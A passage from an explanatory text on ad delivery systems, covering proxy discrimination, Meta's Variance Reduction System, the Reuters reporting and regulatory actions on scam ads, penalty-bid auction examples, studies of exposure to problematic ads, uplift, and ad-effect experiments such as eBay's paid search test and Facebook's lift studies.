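As in the job-loss example, fitting the clicks is enough to produce this prediction. If the record contains three habits, each found in 75% of men and 25% of women and independent of the others, the average prediction is about 2.5% for men and 1.5% for women. With ten such habits, it is about 2.9% and 1.1%, almost what the model would predict if it were given each person's sex. If an engineer deleted one or several habits, the rest would make up for most of the loss.

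Deleting every input related to gender would solve the problem, but nearly everything in a long history of behaviour is slightly related to gender, so what remained might be useless for predicting clicks. The lookalike tool is harder still to fix, because the advertiser has asked for people who resemble those on the list. If everyone on the list is a woman, whatever distinguishes women from men is part of the resemblance.

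### The Breakfast Club

Advertisers can find proxies too. Between 2017 and 2024, Facebook repeatedly removed options that let them target or exclude people by race, religion, politics or other sensitive traits. In *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*, Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied what political advertisers used instead in the five weeks before the 2022 US midterm elections. They collected the targeting choices of more than 22,000 advertising accounts, which used over 19,000 interests, behaviours and demographic traits.

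The researchers measured the skew of these options without relying on the options' names. One method checked how common each option was among people whose race or politics they already knew. The other looked at which Facebook pages were popular with people who had a given interest, and used a separate dataset on the political leanings of websites. The two methods agreed closely. Advertisers had spent millions of dollars on ads that included or excluded people by interests with a strong political or racial skew, and both sides of American politics did this.

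One targeting option that worked as a proxy for race was an interest in "The Breakfast Club (movie)". Most of the users Facebook assigned this interest were Black, probably because the system had confused the 1985 film with a radio show of the same name. The option worked even though its label was wrong, because a proxy only has to sort people into the right groups.

Sapiezynski and colleagues conclude that advertisers got round the restrictions. The data include the options advertisers chose but not their reasons, and some may have picked an interest only for its subject. The effect on who saw the ads is the same either way, and it is harder to notice than with a setting called "African-American Affinity", which Facebook used to offer.

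### Constraining the outcome

A different kind of remedy measures who saw an ad and corrects its delivery. In 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case accusing it of discriminatory housing advertising, before any court had ruled on the allegations. Under the settlement, Meta agreed to give up Special Ad Audiences and built a remedy of this kind, the Variance Reduction System. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes and tests the system.

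The system compares two numbers for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad views, from any advertiser, that went to people in the ad's target audience over the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the views of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each account for 50% of the eligible views, and the ad's own views are 40% male and 60% female, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. One view in ten would have to move from women to men to match. (In statistics, "variance" normally means something else.)

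While an ad is running, Meta periodically measures its variance, taking gender from people's profiles and estimating race from surname and ZIP code. When an ad slot opens for a viewer, a model can raise or lower the advertiser's bid so that the ad wins more auctions for groups it has reached too little and fewer for groups it has reached too much. The rest of the auction stays the same.

The model that adjusts the bids uses the latest variance and an embedding that summarises the viewer, but not the viewer's gender or race. It can reduce the skew only if the embedding is related to gender and race. The remedy therefore depends on the same proxies that made removing protected attributes ineffective.

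The settlement required at least 91.7% of housing ads with 1,000 or more views to have a variance of no more than 10% by gender, and at least 81% to meet the same limit by race. An outside reviewer checked the figures every four months, but it worked from totals that Meta supplied and ran no ads of its own.

### What the independent test found

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of the system in 2025. Meta can reject housing ads that aren't labelled as housing, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services instead. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as housing to switch the system on and once without the label. They made 18 comparisons for race and 18 for gender, with a budget of $20 per ad.

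The system reduced the skew. It brought the racial variance from above 10% in all 18 comparisons to below 10% in every one, and below 5% in 15 of them. The gender variance needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases.

These figures have a weakness. Outsiders can't see the eligible ratio, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that had the system switched on, and those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. But the ads covered six very different subjects, and there is no reason to expect their audiences to be similar unless something was making them similar.

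With the correction system on, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. We would expect part of this from Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation, since a fixed budget buys fewer views if the under-served group is more expensive to reach. In four of six comparisons with the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it than before. Critics of fairness rules call this "levelling down", because it reduces the gap without benefiting the disadvantaged group.

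Some of that cost may be avoidable. The researchers also divided the $20 equally among four separate campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most comparisons this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal views, and an employer usually could not split a campaign this way itself. *Algorithm-Based Advertising* points out that anti-discrimination laws in many countries forbid companies to aim a job ad at one gender, which also blocks a fairly simple way to correct the skew. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget for the advertiser.

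The targets can fail in the way Goodhart's law describes. Variance is a measurable proxy for equal access to housing, but it is based on views instead of people. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. The targets also count every campaign equally, whatever its size. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of the views, so a platform could meet the racial target while leaving most views uncorrected. Nothing indicates that Meta has done this, but the agreement would allow it.

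Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it seems weaker. The audience for the hair-product ad was 60–65% Black with the system off, 43–44% Black when the researchers labelled the ad as housing, and 55–60% Black when they labelled it as a job or credit ad. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, but it gives an idea of how the system works without a legal target.

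The Justice Department said that court oversight of the agreement would run until 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta is free in late 2026 to keep the system for housing ads, loosen it or switch it off. An extension would have gone against the direction of federal policy, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, the legal doctrine under which a neutral practice can count as discrimination because of its effects.

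### Job ads and sensitive data in Europe

European equality bodies have gone further on job ads than the American settlement did. The campaign group Global Witness bought job ads in several European countries without restricting them by gender, found that Facebook delivered them according to gender stereotypes, and filed complaints jointly with local organisations. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta had unlawfully discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch users. In October 2025 France's Defender of Rights decided that Facebook's delivery of job ads was indirect discrimination, a practice that looks neutral but puts one gender at a disadvantage without good reason.

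Neither decision binds Meta as a court judgment would. Meta disagreed with the French decision. It had earlier told Global Witness that it does not let advertisers target job ads by gender, but the complaint was about ad delivery rather than targeting.

In the European Union, Article 26 of the Digital Services Act also bars platforms from showing people ads based on profiling that uses special categories of personal data. These categories, defined in EU data protection law, include health, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. A system that shows mechanics' jobs mainly to men therefore doesn't break this rule just by using gender, and women who aren't shown the ads have to rely on equality law.

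A separate EU regulation on political ads explicitly covers delivery. According to Sapiezynski and colleagues, platforms need a person's explicit consent before using their data to target these ads, and they may not use data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation for targeting or delivery. The regulation does not ban narrow targeting altogether.

The EU's Court of Justice has mostly settled, in principle, that inferred data can count as sensitive. In 2022 it held that the name of someone's partner can be protected data because it can reveal sexual orientation. In 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, it held that visits to certain websites can be protected too. This applies whether or not the inference is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to learn anything sensitive. By that reasoning, Target's pregnancy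 score would be health data in Europe, even when it was wrong.

As with Washington State's law on health data, the rule is hard to apply to a model that only predicts clicks. An American who likes country music is more likely to be white, but that interest hardly reveals their race. If all data that shifts the odds counted as sensitive, a platform could use almost nothing from a person's history. But a rule that covered only recorded labels would let a system legally single out people who are ill or pregnant, as long as nobody named the group. The court has rejected this narrow reading, but it has not said how strongly an embedding must be related to a person's health or ethnicity before ads based on it become illegal.

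## Scam ads on Meta's platforms

An ad system records the same engagement signal whether someone falls for a fake investment ad or finds a product they wanted. In November and December 2025, Reuters published several articles, mostly by Jeff Horwitz, on how Meta deals with scam ads. They draw on internal documents that Meta's finance, legal, engineering and safety staff wrote over about four years. The series won a Pulitzer Prize, and the full text is on the Pulitzer Prizes website.

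The articles quote and summarise the documents, so outsiders can't easily judge the context. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams".

### What the documents describe

According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system tries to match ads to a person's interests. Reuters gives this claim one sentence and does not report how many more scam ads these people see. None of the replies it prints addresses the claim. Gak and colleagues interviewed someone who had noticed the same pattern with diet ads.

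In December 2024, Meta staff estimated that the company's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. More than three billion people use the platforms on a typical day, so each would see four or five of these ads on average. Another internal estimate was that Meta earned about $7 billion a year from them. A broader estimate, which also covered ads for illegal gambling and banned products, was $16 billion, or 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the broader estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said that it counted many legitimate ads and that Meta had later arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to give. Reuters did not report a separate response to the 15 billion figure.

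Meta's software estimates the probability that each advertiser is a fraudster. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. If the estimates are accurate and Meta's only other option is to do nothing, this threshold makes sense only if banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much damage as keeping a fraudster (0.95 ÷ 0.05). Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, and some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and keep running ads.

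Stone defended Meta's enforcement, saying that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that the company had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. The fall in reports is encouraging, but reports are only a proxy for scams, because people who believe a scam ad have no reason to report it.

According to another document, from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of that year could not take any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That is roughly 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta estimated it earned every six months from scam ads with a higher legal risk. The manager in charge wrote that the limit also covered honest ads that Meta blocked by mistake. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

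Staff wrote in a November 2024 document that the $3.5 billion almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators over scam ads. They added that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to force them. Stone denied that this was company policy. Meta's own targets were to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

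Meta's experience in China suggests that enforcement can work quickly. Meta calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team after what a document called a "follow-up from Zuck", and by mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16%. Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China.

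In 2024, Meta introduced "penalty bids," which made suspected fraudsters below the 95% threshold pay more than other advertisers to win an auction. According to the documents, Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall.

### From one click to the next

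The documents contain no detailed explanation of how a click on one scam ad leads to another scam ad, but the general mechanism is familiar from the job-loss example. Suppose that one user in twenty is easily deceived and clicks on 10% of scam ads, while everyone else clicks on 0.5%. (These figures are invented.) With no data on a user, the system would predict a click rate of about 1%. After the user clicks on one scam ad, the chance that they are easily deceived rises from 5% to 51%, and the system should predict a click rate of about 5.4% for the next one.

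Ignoring the ads lowers the estimate much more slowly than clicking raises it. The user would have to ignore 18 scam ads in a row before the predicted rate fell below 2%. Someone who clicks on one in ten has an 85% chance of clicking at least once in those 18 ads, which pushes the estimate back up. The system can treat the clicks simply as a sign of interest in investing.

Fraudsters benefit from an ad system trained on engagement because they are looking for the same people it is built to find, those likely to click. This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, with the click as the measure. A fraudster can raise the click rate by lying about investment returns, and doesn't need to know who will believe the lie because the delivery system learns that from the responses.

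Automated tools for writing ads could make scam advertising easier. For one of the Reuters articles, Horwitz tested Meta's checks by buying ads that asked people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's Advantage+ software offered him ten alternative versions. One began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised "a steady weekly income". Meta suggested that he approve all ten so its system could test them and move his money to those that performed best.

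Horwitz declined the other versions and ran his own wording. More than 20,000 people saw the ads, and over three dozen sent inquiries, including a man in North Carolina who had been "up all night looking for work". One anecdote doesn't show that the system targeted him because he was out of work. But if Horwitz had approved the other versions, the test would have favored whichever one drew the most responses, even if most of them came from people who were also out of work.

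Meta is better placed to prevent this kind of harm than the platform in the job-loss example, whose log didn't record whether the loan helped or hurt. Meta already estimates how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster. It still has to decide what to do when that estimate is high but below 95%.

### What a penalty does in the auction

In a hypothetical auction, a penalty can reduce total scam views and still leave the remaining ones concentrated on the people most likely to be deceived. This is an inference from the ranking rule, which values an ad at its bid times its estimated action rate (leaving aside the quality term), and not a finding about Meta.

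An honest advertiser bids $1 per click, and everyone clicks on its ad 2% of the time. A fraudster bids $2. The estimated action rate for the scam is 1% for an ordinary user and 5% for someone who has clicked on scams before. The platform suspects fraud and counts only half of the fraudster's bid.

| | Value for an ordinary user | Value for a past scam-clicker |
|---|---|---|
| Honest ad | 2¢ | 2¢ |
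| Scam without the penalty | 2¢ | 10¢ |
| Scam with the penalty | 1¢ | 5¢ |

Without the penalty, the scam ad ties with the honest ad for ordinary users and easily beats it for users who have clicked on scams before. The penalty makes the scam ad lose for ordinary users, but the scam ad still wins for those who have clicked on scams.

Suppose there are 10,000 users, 500 of whom have clicked on scams before, and each opens the app once. If the platform breaks ties by coin toss, the scam gets about 5,250 views without the penalty and 500 with it, a fall of 90%. Clicks on the scam fall from about 73 to 25. The platform could fairly report both as large improvements. However, the 500 people who had already clicked on a scam see just as many scam ads with the penalty as without it, and their share of the scam's audience rises from about 10% to 100%.

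The same thing would happen with other numbers. Lowering a bid raises the estimated action rate an ad needs to win, so the people least likely to respond drop out of the audience first. To keep the scam away from past scam-clickers as well, the platform would have to count less than 40 cents of the fraudster's $2 bid.

Reuters does not report who saw the remaining scam ads after Meta introduced penalty bids. The fall in scam reports that Stone described is consistent with both a fall for everyone and this example. Meta could find out which happened by checking whether people who had previously clicked on scam ads accounted for a larger share of the remaining views.

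The platform could also stop personalising suspicious ads. In *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali and colleagues suggest an "optimization vacuum", in which the platform would not steer harmful ads towards likely responders even if the ads had slipped through its review. In the example, the platform could use the scam's average action rate of 1.2% for everyone instead of a separate rate for each person. On its own, this would make things worse, because the scam would be worth 2.4 cents for every user and would beat the honest ad everywhere. With the penalty as well, the scam would be worth 1.2 cents and would lose everywhere. The two measures work together in this case because the penalty lowers the scam's value for everyone, and without personalisation its value does not stay high for any group.

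### What regulators and courts have done

One remedy regulators favour is making platforms verify who pays for each ad. According to the documents, Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and might reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, and it decided to verify them only where the law required it. Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of Meta's revenue now comes from advertisers it considers verified.

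Taiwan required all advertisers on large platforms to be verified. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29%. Taiwan's government reports that investment scams fell by 96% and impersonation by 94% over a year, but it had also introduced its own scanning software and a portal for complaints. Meta's staff found that its system showed the blocked ads more often in other countries. According to a document from March 2025, the revenue had moved to the "remaining target countries" and the harm would move too. As with the penalty in the constructed auction, fewer scam views in one group do not mean that every other group is safer.

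In Japan, according to the documents, Meta realised that officials were judging it by searching its public Ad Library for scams. Staff ran the same searches and deleted the suspicious ads they found, so that regulators, investigators and journalists would not see them. This removed real scams, and Stone said it was "disingenuous" to call the practice misleading, since an ad deleted from the library also disappears from the platform. But once Meta concentrated on those searches, their results became a worse measure of all the scams on the platform, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

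The European Union has gone furthest in formally accusing Meta. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, a notice of 3 December 2026, millions of scam ads had generated billions of views in the EU. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta had named scam ads as a risk in each of its first four annual assessments and the risk had hardly changed. The Commission also preliminarily found that Meta did too little to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk and gave users poor tools for reporting them.

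Stone replied, "We flat out reject this." He said Meta had removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only the ads Meta removed, so it doesn't show how many it missed. An unnamed senior EU official quoted in Hindustan Times' *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* called Meta's safeguards "easily circumventable".

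The finding is preliminary, and Meta can contest it. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could be up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue. Meta's 2025 revenue was more than $200 billion, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, so the maximum would be about $12 billion. In the internal documents, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. A fine near the maximum would exceed Meta's own estimate of its yearly income from "higher risk" scam ads, and would undercut the reasoning that settlements cost less than the ads bring in.

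Several governments and consumer groups in the United States have sued Meta. In December 2025, the US Virgin Islands accused the company of letting fraudsters use its algorithms and data to target the most vulnerable users, according to MS NOW's *U.S. Virgin Islands sues Meta over child exploitation and scam ads*. Meta said it strongly disagreed with the allegations. The Consumer Federation of America sued in April 2026 over Meta's claims about how safe its platforms are. Lennett (2026), in *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms*, notes that much of this case rests on the Reuters articles, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm them. Rhode Island followed in October, as Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*.

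Courts have so far mostly sided with Meta in private lawsuits over scam ads. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what others post. In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss *Bouck v. Meta* on that ground, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The plaintiffs had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after Facebook and Instagram ads led them to WhatsApp groups. They alleged that the fraudsters had used Meta's tools to produce variations of their ads, including at least 86 that featured one person. The judge held that, if the allegations were true, Meta might have helped create the ads and could therefore lose its protection.

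The judge later dismissed the case anyway because federal securities law overrode the claims, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta sued over crypto fraud*. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* puts the losses in two such cases, both dismissed, at nearly $30 million. In August a California judge dismissed another suit over ads that impersonated financial professionals but gave the plaintiffs one more chance to amend it, according to Price (2026), *Meta Beats Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Again*. Meta also won a case over fake property ads in June, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026).

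In a newer class action, three people who say they lost money to crypto scams allege that Meta's algorithms actively distribute such ads to vulnerable users. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, it could produce records that would test this allegation. The dismissals under securities law did not settle it, because they were based on which law applied.

### What 132 people saw

The panel that Ali and colleagues recruited in 2021 and 2022 provides the best outside record of who sees bad ads on Facebook. Trained coders checked for deception by visiting advertisers' websites and reading reviews. The researchers call the four kinds of ad that participants particularly disliked "problematic". One of these, ads on sensitive subjects, includes ads for credit cards and mortgages, so "problematic" ads are not always harmful.

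For the median participant, about 10% of ads were problematic. Some participants saw them more than three times as often. Deceptive ads were the most concentrated category, with 36 of the 132 participants receiving 80% of the views. For ordinary product ads, 60 participants received the same share. Part of the uneven exposure is due to some people using Facebook more, but that affects ordinary ads as well.

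The researchers then compared demographic groups, adjusting for the other characteristics they had recorded. The table gives the percentage-point difference between each group's share of such ads and the comparison group's. The advertiser's targeting can't explain the differences in the second column.

| Group and type of ad | All ads | Ads with no specific targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Born before 1980, all problematic ads | +5.1 | +7.7 |
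| Born before 1980, clickbait | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| Born before 1980, deceptive ads | +1.1 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Women, all problematic ads | −6.4 | −5.9 |
| Black participants, clickbait | +1.3 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Hispanic participants, deceptive ads | +0.5 (not significant) | +2.8 |

The result for age is the most convincing. Older participants saw more problematic ads overall, and a gap remained even when advertisers had not restricted the audience. Advertisers also contributed, because those running deceptive ads and clickbait included older people in their audiences more often than other advertisers did. Women saw fewer problematic ads mainly because they saw fewer financial ads, some of which may have been useful.

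The results for race and ethnicity are weaker. Ali and colleagues conclude that Black participants saw more clickbait only when advertisers targeted them. But the estimate is almost the same in both columns, and it may have lost significance in the second only because that column contains far fewer ads. The finding on deceptive ads rests on 16 Hispanic participants. It is also one of 36 comparisons in the second analysis. We would expect about two of those to pass the usual significance threshold by chance, although this finding passes a stricter threshold.

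The panel covered only desktop use, and the coders could check only about a third of the ads it collected. Participants had all agreed to install a browser extension that recorded their ads, and the people most at risk from scams might be more or less willing than others to do that. The researchers also could not see advertisers' budgets. Most importantly, they did not track whether participants who clicked on a scam saw more scams later, so the study neither confirms nor refutes the loop that the Meta documents describe. A similar panel could test for this loop if its extension also recorded clicks.

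### Do targeted ads bring better or worse offers?

Most of the ads in the panel were not problematic, and about 69% were for everyday products, services or news. Participants disliked 29% of the everyday ads they rated, compared with 49% of the deceptive ones. Targeting could therefore benefit most people even while scam ads cause harm.

In theory, targeted advertising can help or harm buyers. It can help a small firm that can't afford to advertise to everyone reach the few people who want its unusual product. But an ad auction also favours sellers with high profit margins. Suppose two shops sell a blender for $50, and one pays $40 for a good blender while the other pays $15 for a poor one. The first can bid up to $10 per sale and the second up to $35. If people are equally likely to buy from either, the shop with the worse blender can win the auction. Refunds, bad reviews and the auction's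 quality term work against that shop, though perhaps only after it has sold many blenders.

*Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2023) compared products from ads participants had seen online with competing products from ordinary search results and with random products. The advertised products were more relevant than the random ones, largely because participants had already searched for them. But they came from lower-quality vendors than the products in the search results, and identical products cost more in the ads. This suggests that people would often do better to search for a product than to buy it from an ad. The study did not include untargeted ads, which might have been worse still, so it doesn't show that targeting made the offers worse.

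Other studies are more favourable to advertising. Sahni and Zhang (2024), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, randomly varied the prominence of ads on a search engine and found that people who saw more ads later used the search engine slightly more. This suggests that some of them found the ads useful, but search ads are based on what a person has just typed and may have little in common with ads based on a long history of behaviour.

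Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used an experiment in which Facebook had shown no ads to a random group of users for years. They asked users with and without ads how much money they would want to give up Facebook for a month, and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. So for the typical user, the annoyance of ads is either small or roughly offset by useful offers. Some of the researchers worked at Meta, but the random assignment makes this stronger evidence about the overall effect of ads than a comparison of products. However, the experiment compares ads with no ads at all, and a typical user's answer would barely change if most of the harm fell on a small group, as most of the deceptive ads did in the panel.

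## What ad experiments show about cause

The experiment that hid all ads from a random group of Facebook users tested the overall effect of advertising on people. Advertisers can run a narrower test by withholding one campaign from a random part of its audience to measure how many sales the ads caused. A system that predicts responses well can still give a badly wrong estimate of how many sales the ads caused.

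### Four kinds of customer

Uplift compares two probabilities. For people with a given record x,

uplift(x) = P(buys, if shown the ad, given x) − P(buys, if not shown the ad, given x)

If the advertiser wants purchases, the estimated action rate is the first of these probabilities. The second doesn't appear in the auction at all.

Suppose a coffee company could sort its audience into four groups of 1,000 people each. (The figures are invented.)

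| Group | Buy if shown the ad | Buy if not shown it | Uplift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy anyway | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Buy mainly if shown the ad | 10% | 2% | +8 |
| Almost never buy | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Buy less if shown the ad | 4% | 6% | −2 |

People in the last group might have been about to order when a pushy ad put them off. If the company can pay for 1,000 showings, a model trained on purchases shows the ad only to people who would buy anyway. The log records 300 purchases, none of them caused by the ad. A model trained on uplift would pick the people who buy mainly if shown the ad. The log would then record 100 purchases, 80 of them caused by the ad. With a budget for 3,000 showings, the purchase model also reaches the people whom the ad puts off, because 4% of them still buy. The log now records 440 purchases, but the ad has added only 60.

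Click models have the same bias, since someone already looking for the shop may click on its ad simply because it is the nearest link.

Withholding an ad from randomly chosen people shows only its average effect on behaviour, called uplift, because nobody can both see an ad and not see it. An average uplift of zero could mean that the ad changes nobody's behaviour, or that it gains as many buyers as it loses. For example, a loan ad could leave the total number of loans unchanged while replacing borrowers who can repay with borrowers who can't.

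Effects are also much harder to measure than responses. About 100 people from each group are enough to distinguish a group that clicks 10% of the time from one that clicks 1% of the time. But if 1% of people buy without an ad and 1.05% buy with it, an experiment needs about 640,000 people in each half to detect the difference. (Both numbers use the usual standard, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.) Ad systems therefore get much more evidence about who responds to ads than about whom the ads affect.

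### When eBay stopped its search ads

In 2012, eBay paid search engines to show its ads to people who searched for "eBay". Many of them clicked on the ads and then bought something, so the ads looked very profitable. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) tested whether the ads had caused those purchases.

eBay stopped these ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine but kept them running on Google for comparison. Nearly all the lost visitors, 99.5%, came anyway by clicking on eBay's free link in the search results. The ads had mostly charged eBay for people who were on their way to its site. Blake and colleagues found no measurable short-term benefit from them.

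Ads on other searches, such as "used guitar", were more likely to reach new customers. To test these ads, eBay stopped them for 60 days in about 30% of American media markets, chosen at random. Sales fell by less than 1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When Blake and colleagues used only ordinary sales data, they estimated a profit of more than 1,600% on the ads, even after adjusting for time and region. When they used the experiment, they estimated a loss of 63%, with a wide margin of error, which means each dollar of advertising brought back about 37 cents.

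The average hid a difference between customers. The ads increased purchases by new and infrequent users, but most of the money went on clicks by frequent users, who would have bought anyway. These two kinds of user correspond to the coffee company's first two groups. The result shows that a company with excellent sales data can badly misjudge its own ads, but it may not apply to a small shop that few people have heard of, and a two-month experiment can miss slower effects.

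### Facebook's experiments

Facebook's Conversion Lift tool measures a campaign's effect by running an experiment inside the ad auction. It randomly divides the advertiser's target audience into a test group and a control group, and the ad competes for slots in both. When the ad wins a slot for someone in the control group, Facebook shows that person the runner-up instead, which they would have seen without the campaign.

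Some people in the test group never see the ad, because they don't open the app or another ad wins. Comparing the whole test group with the control group therefore gives the effect of being eligible for the ad. To get the effect on people who saw it, researchers divide that effect by the share of the test group who saw it. For example, 77% of a test group might see the ad, and 1.077% of the group might buy, compared with 1% of the control group. Among people who saw the ad, it raised the purchase rate by 0.1 percentage points (0.077 ÷ 0.77). Researchers usually report this increase as lift, a percentage of the purchases that would have happened anyway.

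Many campaigns run without a control group, so analysts compare people who saw the ad with people who didn't and try to adjust for the differences between them. The groups differ partly because people who spend more time on Facebook see more ads and tend to shop more online, and partly because the delivery system shows the ad to people it predicts will buy.

Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, checked such adjustments against 15 American experiments at Facebook. The usual methods overestimated how well the ads worked. In half of the experiments, every method got the percentage increase in purchases wrong by a factor of three.

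Fifteen experiments is a small sample, and better methods or more data might have closed the gap. In *Close Enough?* (2022), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer tried both, using 663 large experiments from late 2019 and early 2020. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including age, interests, recent activity and earlier purchases from the advertiser. For each experiment, they tried to recover the ad's effect from the test group alone.

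The researchers used two methods. Matching estimates each person's chance of seeing the ad, then compares viewers with non-viewers who had a similar chance. Double machine learning trains one model to predict who sees the ad and another to predict who buys, then estimates the ad's effect from the variation these predictions don't explain. The table gives the median lift across experiments.

| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
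|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying or registering | 5% | 24% | 64% |

A lift of 5% means that of every 105 people who saw the ad and bought, 100 would have bought without it. An analyst who trusted the matching estimate for final steps would believe that the ad had won 64 extra customers instead of five for every 100 who would have bought anyway.

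One of the inputs was Facebook's estimated action rate, its prediction of how likely each person was to respond to each ad. Even with this and thousands of other facts, the analysts could not work out what effect the ads had. Gordon and colleagues think the main problem is the data. Whether a person sees an ad depends on everything in that particular auction, including the rival bids, and Facebook doesn't normally keep those details for later analysis. A platform that did keep them might get better estimates, but storing them would cost a great deal.

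Both methods did worse on campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. Many of these people would probably have bought anyway, which makes the ad's effect harder to measure. The sample covers only large campaigns by advertisers who chose to experiment, and one of the researchers worked at Meta. Neither fact is an obvious reason to expect ordinary methods to work better elsewhere, since most advertisers have less data than Facebook.

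### Two ads, two audiences

Platforms offer A/B tests to help advertisers learn which of two ads works better. The platform randomly divides the audience in two and makes each half eligible to see one of the ads. Within each half, it then delivers the ad as usual, choosing the people most likely to respond to it. As a result, the people who see one ad may differ from those who see the other, even though the two halves are alike.

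Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, found that ads with the same eligible audience reached different shares of women in a recruiting test for the City of Detroit. They ran 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram, and everyone aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall was eligible to see them, except people in Canada. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw the ads for a domestic violence officer, 49.7% for a data analyst and 47.4% for a patrol officer. Women also made up 57% of the audience for a public service campaign against truancy and 50.8% for a police sports league ad, both included for comparison.

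These gaps are modest, and Braun and Schwartz do not show that the gaps changed which job ad won. But gender is one of the few audience traits a platform reports. The audiences may differ more in ways that only the delivery system's data reflect, and advertisers cannot adjust for those differences.

For example, suppose a lender tests a calm ad ("Compare our rates") against an urgent one ("Money in your account today"), and everyone prefers the calm ad. Newly jobless people click on the calm ad 11% of the time and the urgent ad 10% of the time, while other people click on them 1.2% and 1% of the time. The delivery system shows the calm ad to a typical audience, 1% of whom have just lost a job, but shows the urgent ad to an audience that is 40% newly jobless. As in the job-loss example, a click costs a newly jobless person $20 and benefits anyone else by $5.

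| Per 10,000 views | Calm ad | Urgent ad |
|---|---|---|
| Newly jobless people in the audience | 100 | 4,000 |
| Clicks by newly jobless people | 11 | 400 |
| Clicks by others | 119 | 60 |
| Click rate | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| Total benefit to users | +$374 | −$7,700 |

The lender sees only the click rates, and the urgent ad's rate is more than three times the calm ad's. Its marketing staff may conclude that customers like urgency and use the same words on posters and in emails. But the urgent ad would have drawn only about 109 clicks from the calm ad's audience, fewer than the 130 the calm ad drew. The urgent ad had a higher click rate because its audience was more vulnerable, but the lender attributes the difference to the message.

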